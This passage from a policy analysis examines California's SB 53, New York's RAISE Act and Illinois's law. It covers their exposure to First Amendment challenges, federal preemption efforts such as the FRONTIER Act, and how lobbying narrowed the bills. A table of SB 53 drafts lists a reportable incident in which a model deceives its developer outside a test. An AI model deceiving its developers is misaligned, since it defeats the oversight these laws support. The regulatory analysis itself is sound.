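The climate decision that the judges cited may be more important for SB 53 than either case about a technology company. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California laws that business groups had challenged. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court let California require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech because they are facts that matter to investors.

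The court found that two other California requirements probably violate the First Amendment: that companies report emissions from their suppliers and customers, which they don't control, and that they publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says the court objected that the risk reports require companies to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

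This ruling is also preliminary. WilmerHale thought further review was likely and a Supreme Court appeal possible. A request for review by a larger panel of judges is generally due around 23 November.

### Which SB 53 duties are most exposed

None of these rulings concerned SB 53, so the comparisons in the table are inferences.

| Duty under SB 53 | Closest comparison | How easily California could defend it |
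|---|---|---|
| Publish the release date, languages and intended uses | AB 2013's data summaries | Easily, since these are plain facts about a product |
| Report critical safety incidents | A company's own emissions | Fairly easily, since most reports concern past events |
| Summarise test results and the role of outside evaluators | AB 2013 and a company's own emissions | Fairly easily, if the summary sticks to what happened |
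| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk | Climate risk reports | Less easily, since an assessment includes a prediction |
| Publish thresholds for catastrophic risk | AB 587's category reports | Uncertain |
| Justify changes to the framework | AB 587's category reports | Uncertain, since a company must give its reasons |
| Send the state summaries of internal risk | Climate risk reports | Less easily, since an internal model may have no customers |

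Like AB 587's category reports, SB 53's framework requires a company to explain how it defines and handles a disputed subject chosen by the state. California could point out that SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds. But Smith gave little weight to a similar point about AB 587, which required companies to report only the policies they already had. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to have a framework.

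A company's definition of hate speech, though, puts it on one side of a political argument, while its test for whether a model can help someone make nerve gas is mostly a technical matter. Customers could reasonably want to know the result before they build a business on the model. If a court read the framework as a description of how a company makes its product, it would probably treat it as commercial speech, but it probably would not if it read the framework as an essay on whether AI might escape human control.

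The comparison with climate risk is also imperfect, because a developer can test its own model, whereas a climate risk report may depend on what legislators and customers will do in ten years. But the developer is also making a prediction if it uses its test results to say how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. If it reports the 8 successful break-ins and then says that "the remaining risk is acceptable," it has added an opinion to a fact about the model.

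California would also need evidence that the disclosures do some good. According to WilmerHale, the court in the climate case credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where companies had to report them. A comparable study of AI safety reports would be hard to do, because the catastrophes the reports are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is compelling, but under strict scrutiny the state would also have to show that a less restrictive method wouldn't work. The court suggested that California could encourage voluntary climate reports instead. A challenger could make the same suggestion about AI and point to the system cards that companies published before any law required them.

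### Whether anyone has sued over the AI safety laws

On 22 June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold discussed a challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act as a possibility, and the AI case they described as under way was xAI's. This is reasonable evidence that nobody had brought a prominent suit against either law by then. Someone may have sued between then and December. They were also writing two weeks before Governor Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, so their account can't show whether anyone has challenged that law.

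Large developers have some reasons not to sue. The penalties are small for them, several already published similar documents, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Suing to avoid describing safety tests would also draw attention to them. Even if no one sues in the first year, challenges could come later. New York's act and most of the Illinois law start only in January 2027, and a trade group could sue on behalf of companies that would rather not sue themselves. The Justice Department's AI litigation task force could also bring its own challenges.

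Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the xAI appeal could nullify other transparency laws, including ones already in force. A broad ruling for xAI would endanger SB 53, since California's federal courts must follow the Ninth Circuit. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, whose judges could disagree with the decision, so only the Supreme Court could settle the question for all three states.

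### How the threat of a suit affects a bill

A legislature has to consider lawsuits long before anyone files one. Defending a law takes years of government lawyers' time, and a court may block the law in the meantime. If the government loses, later challengers can use the precedent against better laws. An opponent can therefore gain concessions by credibly threatening to sue, without paying for a case or risking a loss.

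It is hard to tell how often this happens. Late amendments to SB 53 would give companies less to challenge in court. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists simpler disclosure requirements, an exemption for false statements a company made reasonably and in good faith, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But the committee doesn't attribute these changes to fear of a lawsuit, and ordinary lobbying could explain all of them.

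Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgments, to connect the disclosures to products, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Legislators can also write each duty so that it works without the others. In both *X Corp.* and the climate case, the Ninth Circuit found parts of the law probably unconstitutional and sent the case back for a lower court to decide how much of the rest could survive without them.

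A cautious legislature might follow this advice by cutting the risk assessments and keeping the release dates and contact details, but the resulting law would be easy to defend and not very useful. It could instead replace some of the assessments with facts by requiring companies to publish the number of attempts, the testers' tools and the success rate, which SB 53 lets them leave out. That requirement would probably be easier to defend than one to summarise the company's opinion of the risk, and it would give outside researchers more information.

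## The argument for one national rule

OpenAI, CCIA and other opponents of state bills have said they would prefer one set of federal rules. The argument has some merit. Federal officials and legislators have proposed reporting requirements since 2024, so outsiders can check whether these opponents object only to state rules or to reporting requirements in general by looking at whether they supported the federal proposals.

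### What a federal rule could do better

The disasters these laws concern would cross state borders. If someone in Ohio used a California company's model to make a pathogen, people all over the country could die. Yet Ohioans can't vote for the California legislators who might make the rules too weak or too strict. Congress answers to voters in every state, including everyone who might be hurt and everyone who would bear the cost of the rules.

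Federal agencies also know more about weapons. In OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that some safety tests need sensitive information and national security expertise that no state has. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and the federal government keeps much of that information secret. OpenAI had agreed to work on such tests with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. This is a strong reason for the federal government to do the testing, but a weaker reason to stop California from making companies publish summaries of their own tests.

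The third argument is that separate state laws make companies duplicate work. OpenAI (2025) warned that the 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures could create a patchwork of rules. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced that year, according to Broadband Breakfast, but only three states have enacted a frontier disclosure law. The more serious worry is that each new state law can change a definition, and that attorneys general and courts in different states may interpret even identical wording differently.

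### How far the three state laws conflict

The table compares the main duties that California, New York and Illinois place on a large developer and gives one way to satisfy all three states.

| Duty | How the states differ | What would satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | New York wants it "in detail" | The detailed version |
| Summarise risk assessments at release | Hardly at all | Probably one system card |
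| Send summaries of internal risk | Different rules on the schedule | Probably a summary every three months |
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | A report within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life | Same 24-hour deadline | A report within 24 hours |
| Commission a yearly audit | Illinois only | One audit |
| Register with the state | New York and Illinois only | Two filings |
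| Follow whistleblower rules | California and Illinois have their own | Both sets of rules |

Of the eight duties, two are practically the same in all three states, three differ in detail or timing, and three exist in only one or two of the states. None forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. IAPP's *A view from DC* similarly treats the three state frameworks as close in scope and the audits as Illinois's main difference.

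The duplication still creates extra work. A company that sends quarterly summaries of internal risk to three states makes twelve submissions a year, though it may need to write only four documents. It must report a single serious incident to four offices, because Illinois requires reports to two.

A developer that operates in several states has to meet the strictest state's rule. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but from January 2027 those that also operate in New York will have to be ready to report within 72 hours. Anyone who prefers California's deadline can fairly complain that New York's overrides it in practice. New York's new office can also add its own reporting rules, so the states' laws may diverge further. For now, though, a federal law that only removed the inconsistencies would save companies a modest amount of work.

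### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

Lehane wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, when SB 53 was in the Assembly, but did not name the bill. He asked California to treat frontier developers as "compliant with its state requirements when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's code of practice, or enter a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code and was already committed to working with CAISI, so it could probably have qualified either way.

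In OpenAI's view, California would have given up very little, because a company in the federal or European system would already be doing the safety work and the state would only be sparing it duplicate paperwork. Lehane wrote that the code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that federal and European bodies could do more sophisticated reviews than a state could.

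To Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, the same request would have defeated most of the bill's purpose. Under the EU code, companies mostly report to the regulator, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish information. The federal route could have exempted companies from even more, because an agreement to let CAISI test a model for national security risks would not necessarily require the company to publish a framework, report incidents or protect whistleblowers.

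Lehane's wording also required companies only to sign the EU code, so if a company signed and then ignored part of it, California would have had no rule of its own to enforce. He could have asked for something narrower, such as letting companies file their European documents in California and leaving the attorney general free to act if the documents were false or incomplete. That would have removed the duplication and kept the disclosure. SB 53 as enacted does something similar, but only for incident reports.

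Lehane also wrote in the letter that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if "inconsistent standards" burdened their American rivals. A federal disclosure law would remove the inconsistency, but it would still burden American companies more than Chinese ones that ignored it, so the objection applies nearly as well to a federal law as to a state one.

### The federal reporting rule

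By the time Lehane wrote, the federal government had already proposed a reporting requirement and almost entirely abandoned it. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, which relies on reporting by The Lever, says the Biden administration began work in September 2024 on a rule requiring AI companies to report their experiments to federal regulators. Officials said the rule was meant to prevent dangerous accidents. OpenAI and some AI investors objected.

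President Trump ended Biden's AI policies in January 2025, but the rule stayed on the government's formal agenda until the administration withdrew it in December 2025. The article links the withdrawal to donations from technology executives, though the order of events can't show that one caused the other.

The rule would have applied nationally, so it would not have added to a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI's reaction therefore suggests that it objected to more than inconsistency. But the account is second-hand and gives no detail of what the company disliked. OpenAI could have supported a federal duty in general and still thought this rule was badly written.

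### From the moratorium to the executive order

Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in Congress for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). The House passed the moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Broadband Breakfast counts the removal as a defeat for technology companies.

The idea came back within months. In November 2025 Trump called on House Republicans to ban state AI rules, either through the annual defence bill, which many members feel they have to pass, or in a separate bill. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes the advocacy group Public Citizen asking for a federal floor instead. Trump's attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

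On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The administration also dropped a federal reporting rule that month.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. State law gives way only to the Constitution, a statute passed by Congress, or a valid federal regulation, so the task force has to persuade a judge that one of these applies. The attorney general's memo creating the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), lists the possible grounds: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. It would be hard to argue that federal law preempts SB 53, since the federal government has no comparable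 rules on frontier safety for it to conflict with.

The closest thing to a task-force lawsuit concerned a different kind of law, Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued over the act on 9 April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this was apparently the government's first attempt to void a state AI law since the order. It is unclear whether the task force was responsible. The department's announcement did not mention the task force, and the department did not immediately answer when a reporter asked, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

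No court ruled on the question. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides acts like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

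### The White House and Utah's HB 286

The administration also pressured a state legislature directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and former Google employee, introduced HB 286, a frontier AI bill with almost the same thresholds as California's law and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans. It also went beyond California's law by requiring child protection plans for some large chatbots.

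On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes these words from a report in The Next Web. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Fiefia, then challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote.

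The White House called the bill "unfixable," which suggests that officials objected to Utah having such a law at all. If they had objected only to the differences between Utah's wording and California's, they could have asked Fiefia to change the wording. But this is evidence about the administration, not about AI companies. Broadband Breakfast names no company that lobbied for or against the bill.

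The White House published its own legislative framework five weeks later. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI, Lennett reports. CCIA's Matt Schruers welcomed the framework the same day.

### The draft Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a different bargain in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they released on 4 June 2026. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits, and they could not punish whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In exchange, for three years, states would lose the power to regulate how developers build AI models.

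The draft's central provision would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model but not laws on its use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the draft would override California's law on training data and part of a law on watermarking AI content. It said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the draft does not distinguish that from preemption. The office argued that these laws' standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", and said state attorneys general could still enforce them.

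Federalizing the laws would also have changed what they required. Tech Times reports that the draft gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which is weaker than the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. The draft was stricter on audits, which it required twice a year.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Critics of its preemption clause included Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American trade unions), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states. The lawmakers, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against other state measures. They had reason to worry, because "development" has no obvious boundary. A state law that requires a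 safety test before release could count as a rule about building the model or about deploying it.

Many of these critics did not object to a federal law itself. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

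### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills, partly because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They put the safety rules in the separate FRONTIER Act and narrowed the preemption of state law. Section 9(b), as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting.

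The transparency area covers disclosure "to any State, member of the public, or other person", according to the bill text that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). A state would therefore lose the power to demand confidential reports as well as public ones. Trahan's office listed general laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors and conditions on a state's own purchases among the laws that would survive. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive too, because whistleblower protection is not among the three areas. Their survival matters because the FRONTIER Act left out the draft's whistleblower provisions, an omission that the online essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticises.

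The word "new" could mean that states keep their existing requirements and only lose the power to add more, which would leave SB 53 in force. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, describes the federal framework as taking precedence over new state laws. But according to Trahan's summary, the clause is "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois statutes, all of which predate the bill. A court would start from the text and would not have to follow a sponsor's summary.

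Another difficulty is that developers could spend months under weaker rules than before if the state laws lapsed on the day the federal act passed. The bill gives a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

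States would keep some role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive audit reports and sue developers for penalties under the federal act. But once the US attorney general had sued a company over a violation, no state could start a case over the same violation, and any state case already under way would pause. A state's ability to act would then depend partly on how seriously the federal government pursued its own case.

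The narrower clause won over some of the draft's critics. In *What They're Saying*, a July 2026 release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said it was meaningfully better than the draft, though both still wanted changes. The release quotes people from nine organisations, none of which is an AI developer or an industry trade group.

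On 19 November 2026, after the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline that made the federal act a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. States could keep laws that were more protective than the act, which would override weaker ones. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, New York could keep its own deadline or shorten it to 48 hours, but California's 15 days would no longer be enough. It would be harder to judge a state law with better whistleblower protection but a longer reporting deadline, because someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

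### Whether the objection is to inconsistency or to disclosure

A company that objects only to inconsistent rules should accept a strong federal duty to disclose and not much mind nearly identical state laws, while one that objects to disclosure itself should resist both. The main episodes divide as follows.

| Episode | Position | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, 2024 | OpenAI and some investors objected | Objection to disclosure, on thin evidence |
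| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Technology companies were on the losing side | Objection to state rules of any kind |
| OpenAI's letter, August 2025 | OpenAI asked for an exemption | Some of each |
| SB 53, September 2025 | CCIA and TechNet criticised it; Anthropic backed it | Objection to the duties, for the trade groups |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic backed it; TechNet opposed the audits | Objection to inconsistency, for OpenAI |
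| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Two trade groups backed it | Objection to inconsistency, with a complication |

In September 2025, CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce criticised SB 53 in a letter that complained about its quarterly summaries, the size of its fine and its exclusion of small developers. These complaints would have applied equally to a federal law with the same terms. No other state had such a law in force at the time for SB 53 to conflict with, though the groups may have feared that other states would follow with different versions.

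The moratorium is hard to explain as a wish for consistency. It would have made state rules uniform by removing them, without requiring companies to disclose anything about their tests to the federal government or the public. Congress had passed no federal disclosure law by December 2026, so companies might well have spent those years with no duty to disclose, even if Congress would eventually have filled the gap, as a supporter could argue.

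OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that AI companies objected to inconsistent rules rather than to disclosure itself. OpenAI supported the Illinois law, including its audit provisions. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the California, New York and Illinois legislation was moving the country toward a common baseline. Willing (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* that in August OpenAI suggested amending SB 53 while supporting "compatible" state laws. A company opposed to all disclosure would have had little reason to take these positions.

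OpenAI's position in 2024 and 2025 fits that reading less well. The exemption it wanted from California would have let a voluntary federal agreement replace the duty to publish, which is more than a company concerned only about duplicate work needed to ask for. By 2026 it may have concluded that state laws were coming anyway and that the best it could get was for them to be similar to each other.

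The trade groups' support for the Great American AI Act shows that parts of the industry would accept audits and published frameworks in a federal law. But the draft offered them more than consistent disclosure rules. It would have frozen every state law on the development of AI models, including laws unrelated to safety tests. It's therefore unclear whether the groups wanted the federal requirements or merely accepted them in exchange for the freeze.

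When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that it, too, would prefer a federal approach, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for one. It is the clearest case of a company that preferred one national rule but still supported a state law. Preferring a federal law is therefore a poor excuse for opposing a modest state one, particularly as a company loses nothing by calling for a law that Congress shows no sign of passing.

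### Before the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, but Trahan was still rewriting the bill at the end of November. Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so she would have to reintroduce it. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, and that her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements covering AI systems that help build their successors.

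A Democratic majority makes a broad federal ceiling on state laws unlikely, but it is too small to pass a federal floor that leaves those laws in place alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump's executive order asked Congress for a national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws, close to the opposite of what Trahan now proposes. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), written when Republicans still held both chambers, had already argued that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise.

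States can act sooner than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia will serve in the chamber where HB 286 failed. If more states pass laws with different terms, the case for a single national rule will get stronger. Trahan's federal minimum would not give the industry that rule, because companies would also have to follow any stricter state laws. A trade group might oppose the bill because it requires disclosure or because it lets state laws differ, and its opposition alone would not show which.

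## How lobbying changed the California and New York bills

California and New York both started with bills that would have banned the release of the most dangerous models, but ended up with laws that mostly require companies to describe how they handle the danger. Technology companies and trade groups lobbied hard against the stricter versions. The successive drafts show which duties legislators then removed, though it is harder to tell how many they would have removed without the lobbying.

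### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

SB 1047 would have regulated how developers built and released models as well as what they published. According to the California Legislature's July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the earlier bill would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model and to have a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. It could not have used or released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these requirements. Developers would have had 72 hours to report incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

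Opponents made different arguments. OpenAI wanted to leave frontier safety to the federal government, Chamber of Progress warned about competition, and the International Center for Law & Economics feared harm to open-source models. The AI Alliance, which Meta launched with IBM, also lobbied against the bill, according to the Verge article *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025).

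In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". But he objected to its design. He said the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and where they were heading, and that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. He also criticized it for singling out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

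A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models and puts its main duties on companies with high revenue, so his objection to SB 1047's focus on large models can't have been decisive. His wish for more analysis is more believable, because he convened a working group to provide it and the group's report shaped SB 53. But SB 53 also dropped most of what the industry had disliked in SB 1047, so his signature is consistent with either a wish for more analysis or industry pressure having led to the veto.

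### SB 53 between July and September 2025

Wiener did not revive the release ban, the mandatory shutdown capability or the state board in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, most likely because he needed a bill Newsom would sign. The biggest cut to California's requirements therefore came before anyone had lobbied over the new disclosure duties.

The July draft still required developers to disclose much more information than the final law does. At a hearing on 16 July, the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened it by adding yearly audits from 2030 and a requirement to disclose whether the developer could shut a model down. By 5 September, legislators had removed both additions and much else.

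| Subject | SB 53 after the July hearing | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Developer must say whether it has it | No duty |
| Release despite a catastrophic risk | Developer must publish its reasons | No specific duty to explain |
| Outside evaluators | Developer must publish how much access they had and any limits on what they could say | Developer must summarise how far they were involved |
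| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Model deceives its developer outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
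| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The July draft also required developers to say how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. This requirement and the clause on evaluators' access would together have helped readers judge how good the tests were.

A few changes made the bill stricter. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered the number to 50. The final law also required a short transparency report from frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which the July amendments had left out. Industry lobbying probably didn't cause either change.

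The California Legislature's September analysis lists most of the cuts to the bill and says that legislators narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", but it does not say whose concerns led to which cut. Two groups, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill outright at that point. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

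Opponents did not get every change they wanted. Lawmakers kept the quarterly summaries and the $1 million fine despite complaints from CCIA and its allies, and did not add the 60-day grace period the groups wanted.

Outsiders can't match each cut to a request, because California's open-records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence. When San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, asked for records of Wiener's contacts with the industry, he did not respond and legislative officials refused. Dayen, writing in The American Prospect, says that OpenAI and other technology firms had input into weakening the bill, but he doesn't say which changes they asked for.

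The amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't show whether it supported or opposed a bill. San Francisco Public Press found from state filings that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it wanted some of the rules to be stricter, but a reader who saw only the amount might well have assumed the company opposed it.

### The RAISE Act before it reached the governor

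New York's bill also lost some requirements before the legislature passed it. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists three versions, dated 27 March, 3 June and 10 June 2025. The 3 June text, which the New York State Legislature published, required a yearly independent audit and protected employees and contractors who warned the company or the attorney general about a serious risk.

The audit requirement and employee protections in the 3 June text of New York's RAISE Act seem to have been dropped a week later. Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, worked from the version that passed, and her chart lists no audit requirement and treats whistleblower protection as something only California added. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the audit and the employee protections among the provisions that the 2026 amendments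 removed, but the law firm appears to have compared the amendments with the 3 June text.

That week's changes also narrowed the bill in less obvious ways. The 3 June version covered any model distilled from a frontier model, while the version that passed covered only those that cost more than $5 million in computing power, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The earlier version attributed harm caused by a third party to the developer if the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely. The version that passed did so only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the harm was foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

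Trade groups had complained that spring about audits and about liability for other people's misuse. The bill passed, but without the audits and with a narrower test for third-party harm. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) describes the groups' lobbying of the legislature as unsuccessful, though these changes suggest they may have had some success.

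Some companies had influenced the wording earlier. Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies a first draft in 2024 and a second that December, before he introduced the bill, and that some responded with "very substantive engagement". He said that venture capital groups in California declined to suggest changes and then spent money to kill the bill. This is the sponsor's own account, but lobbying can change a bill without weakening it, as when an engineer points out that a definition makes no sense.

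### Three versions of the RAISE Act

Hochul's office sent its proposed rewrite to the sponsors on 9 December 2025. The final act differed from that proposal, so news reports from that month can easily mislead readers about the law.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
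| Safeguards | Developer must have appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk | Developer describes its general approach | Developer describes its approach in detail and must follow its own framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only show an increased risk | Accounts conflict: no duty, or a 15-day deadline | Within 72 hours, but three of the four types of incident require actual harm |
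| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 90 days after signature, which was 19 March 2026 | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

The last column follows the text of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*. The middle column is less certain because it relies on unnamed people who described the governor's draft to reporters. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* cites a person familiar with the talks who said the draft had dropped the requirement to report security incidents. Dayen's sources said the draft gave companies 15 days to report, or less if someone's life was in imminent danger. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, in Transformer, says companies would have had to report only after harm had occurred.

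Dayen's version is probably the most accurate, because all three reports agree that the proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, and SB 53 has a 15-day reporting requirement. The person who spoke to Axios may have meant that the original, broader requirement had been removed.

Legislators then restored the 72-hour deadline and the higher fine for repeat violations, but not the broader reporting duty. The June bill would have required a developer to report stolen model weights if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended law, like California's, does not require developers to report thefts that hurt nobody.

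A spokesman for Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that Gounardes had written the original clause to avoid this gap in California's law. Gounardes said Hochul's office insisted on California's approach, adding, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

The amended act clearly requires companies to do less about a dangerous model, but it may not be weaker on disclosure. The amendments added requirements for transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. But the June bill required the published safety protocol to describe the company's testing procedure in detail, and Gluck points out that California's text, which New York later copied, refers only to "assessments". New Yorkers may therefore learn more about the results of safety tests and less about how companies run them.

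### How the changes stayed out of public view

The public can read the bill that the legislature passed and the later chapter amendment that changes it. In between, the governor's office marks up the text and negotiates with the sponsors, and nobody has to publish the drafts or say who suggested the changes. The public learned of the December proposal because people who had seen it spoke to reporters.

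In her signing memo of 19 December, Hochul asked for "certain clarifications" about which dangers companies must report, according to San Francisco Public Press. But the amendment that the sponsors filed on 8 January replaced the whole act and was 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the original. In their press release on the day of the signing, the sponsors praised "nation-leading protections" and did not mention the deal.

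The process was partly public. Both chambers had to vote on the amendment, and anyone could read it for more than two months before Hochul signed it. Legislators could in theory have rejected it and let the original act take effect. But that would have broken the agreement on which Hochul had signed the original act, and she could rewrite or veto their other bills. By the time the public saw the new wording, it was very unlikely to change.

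### The campaign against the RAISE Act

The best-documented spending against the bill came from the American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer estimated from state disclosure records and advertising data that the group had spent at least $300,000 by early October 2025. The table also includes the AI Alliance's later advertisements, which Field found in Meta's public ad library.

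| Group | What it paid for | Amount | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network | Contracts with lobbying firms in 2025 | More than $250,000 | Not applicable |
| American Innovators Network | Google ads from late June | Almost $60,000 | Shown more than 6 million times |
| American Innovators Network | Facebook ads from June to early August | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | Shown about 2 million times |
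| AI Alliance | Ads on Meta's platforms from 23 November | Probably $17,000 to $25,000 | Possibly more than 2 million people |

The contracts covered AI regulation across the state, so not all of that money was spent on the RAISE Act. In one of them, the firm J Strategies promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions. A legislator who received such a petition might not have realised that it was paid for under a lobbying contract.

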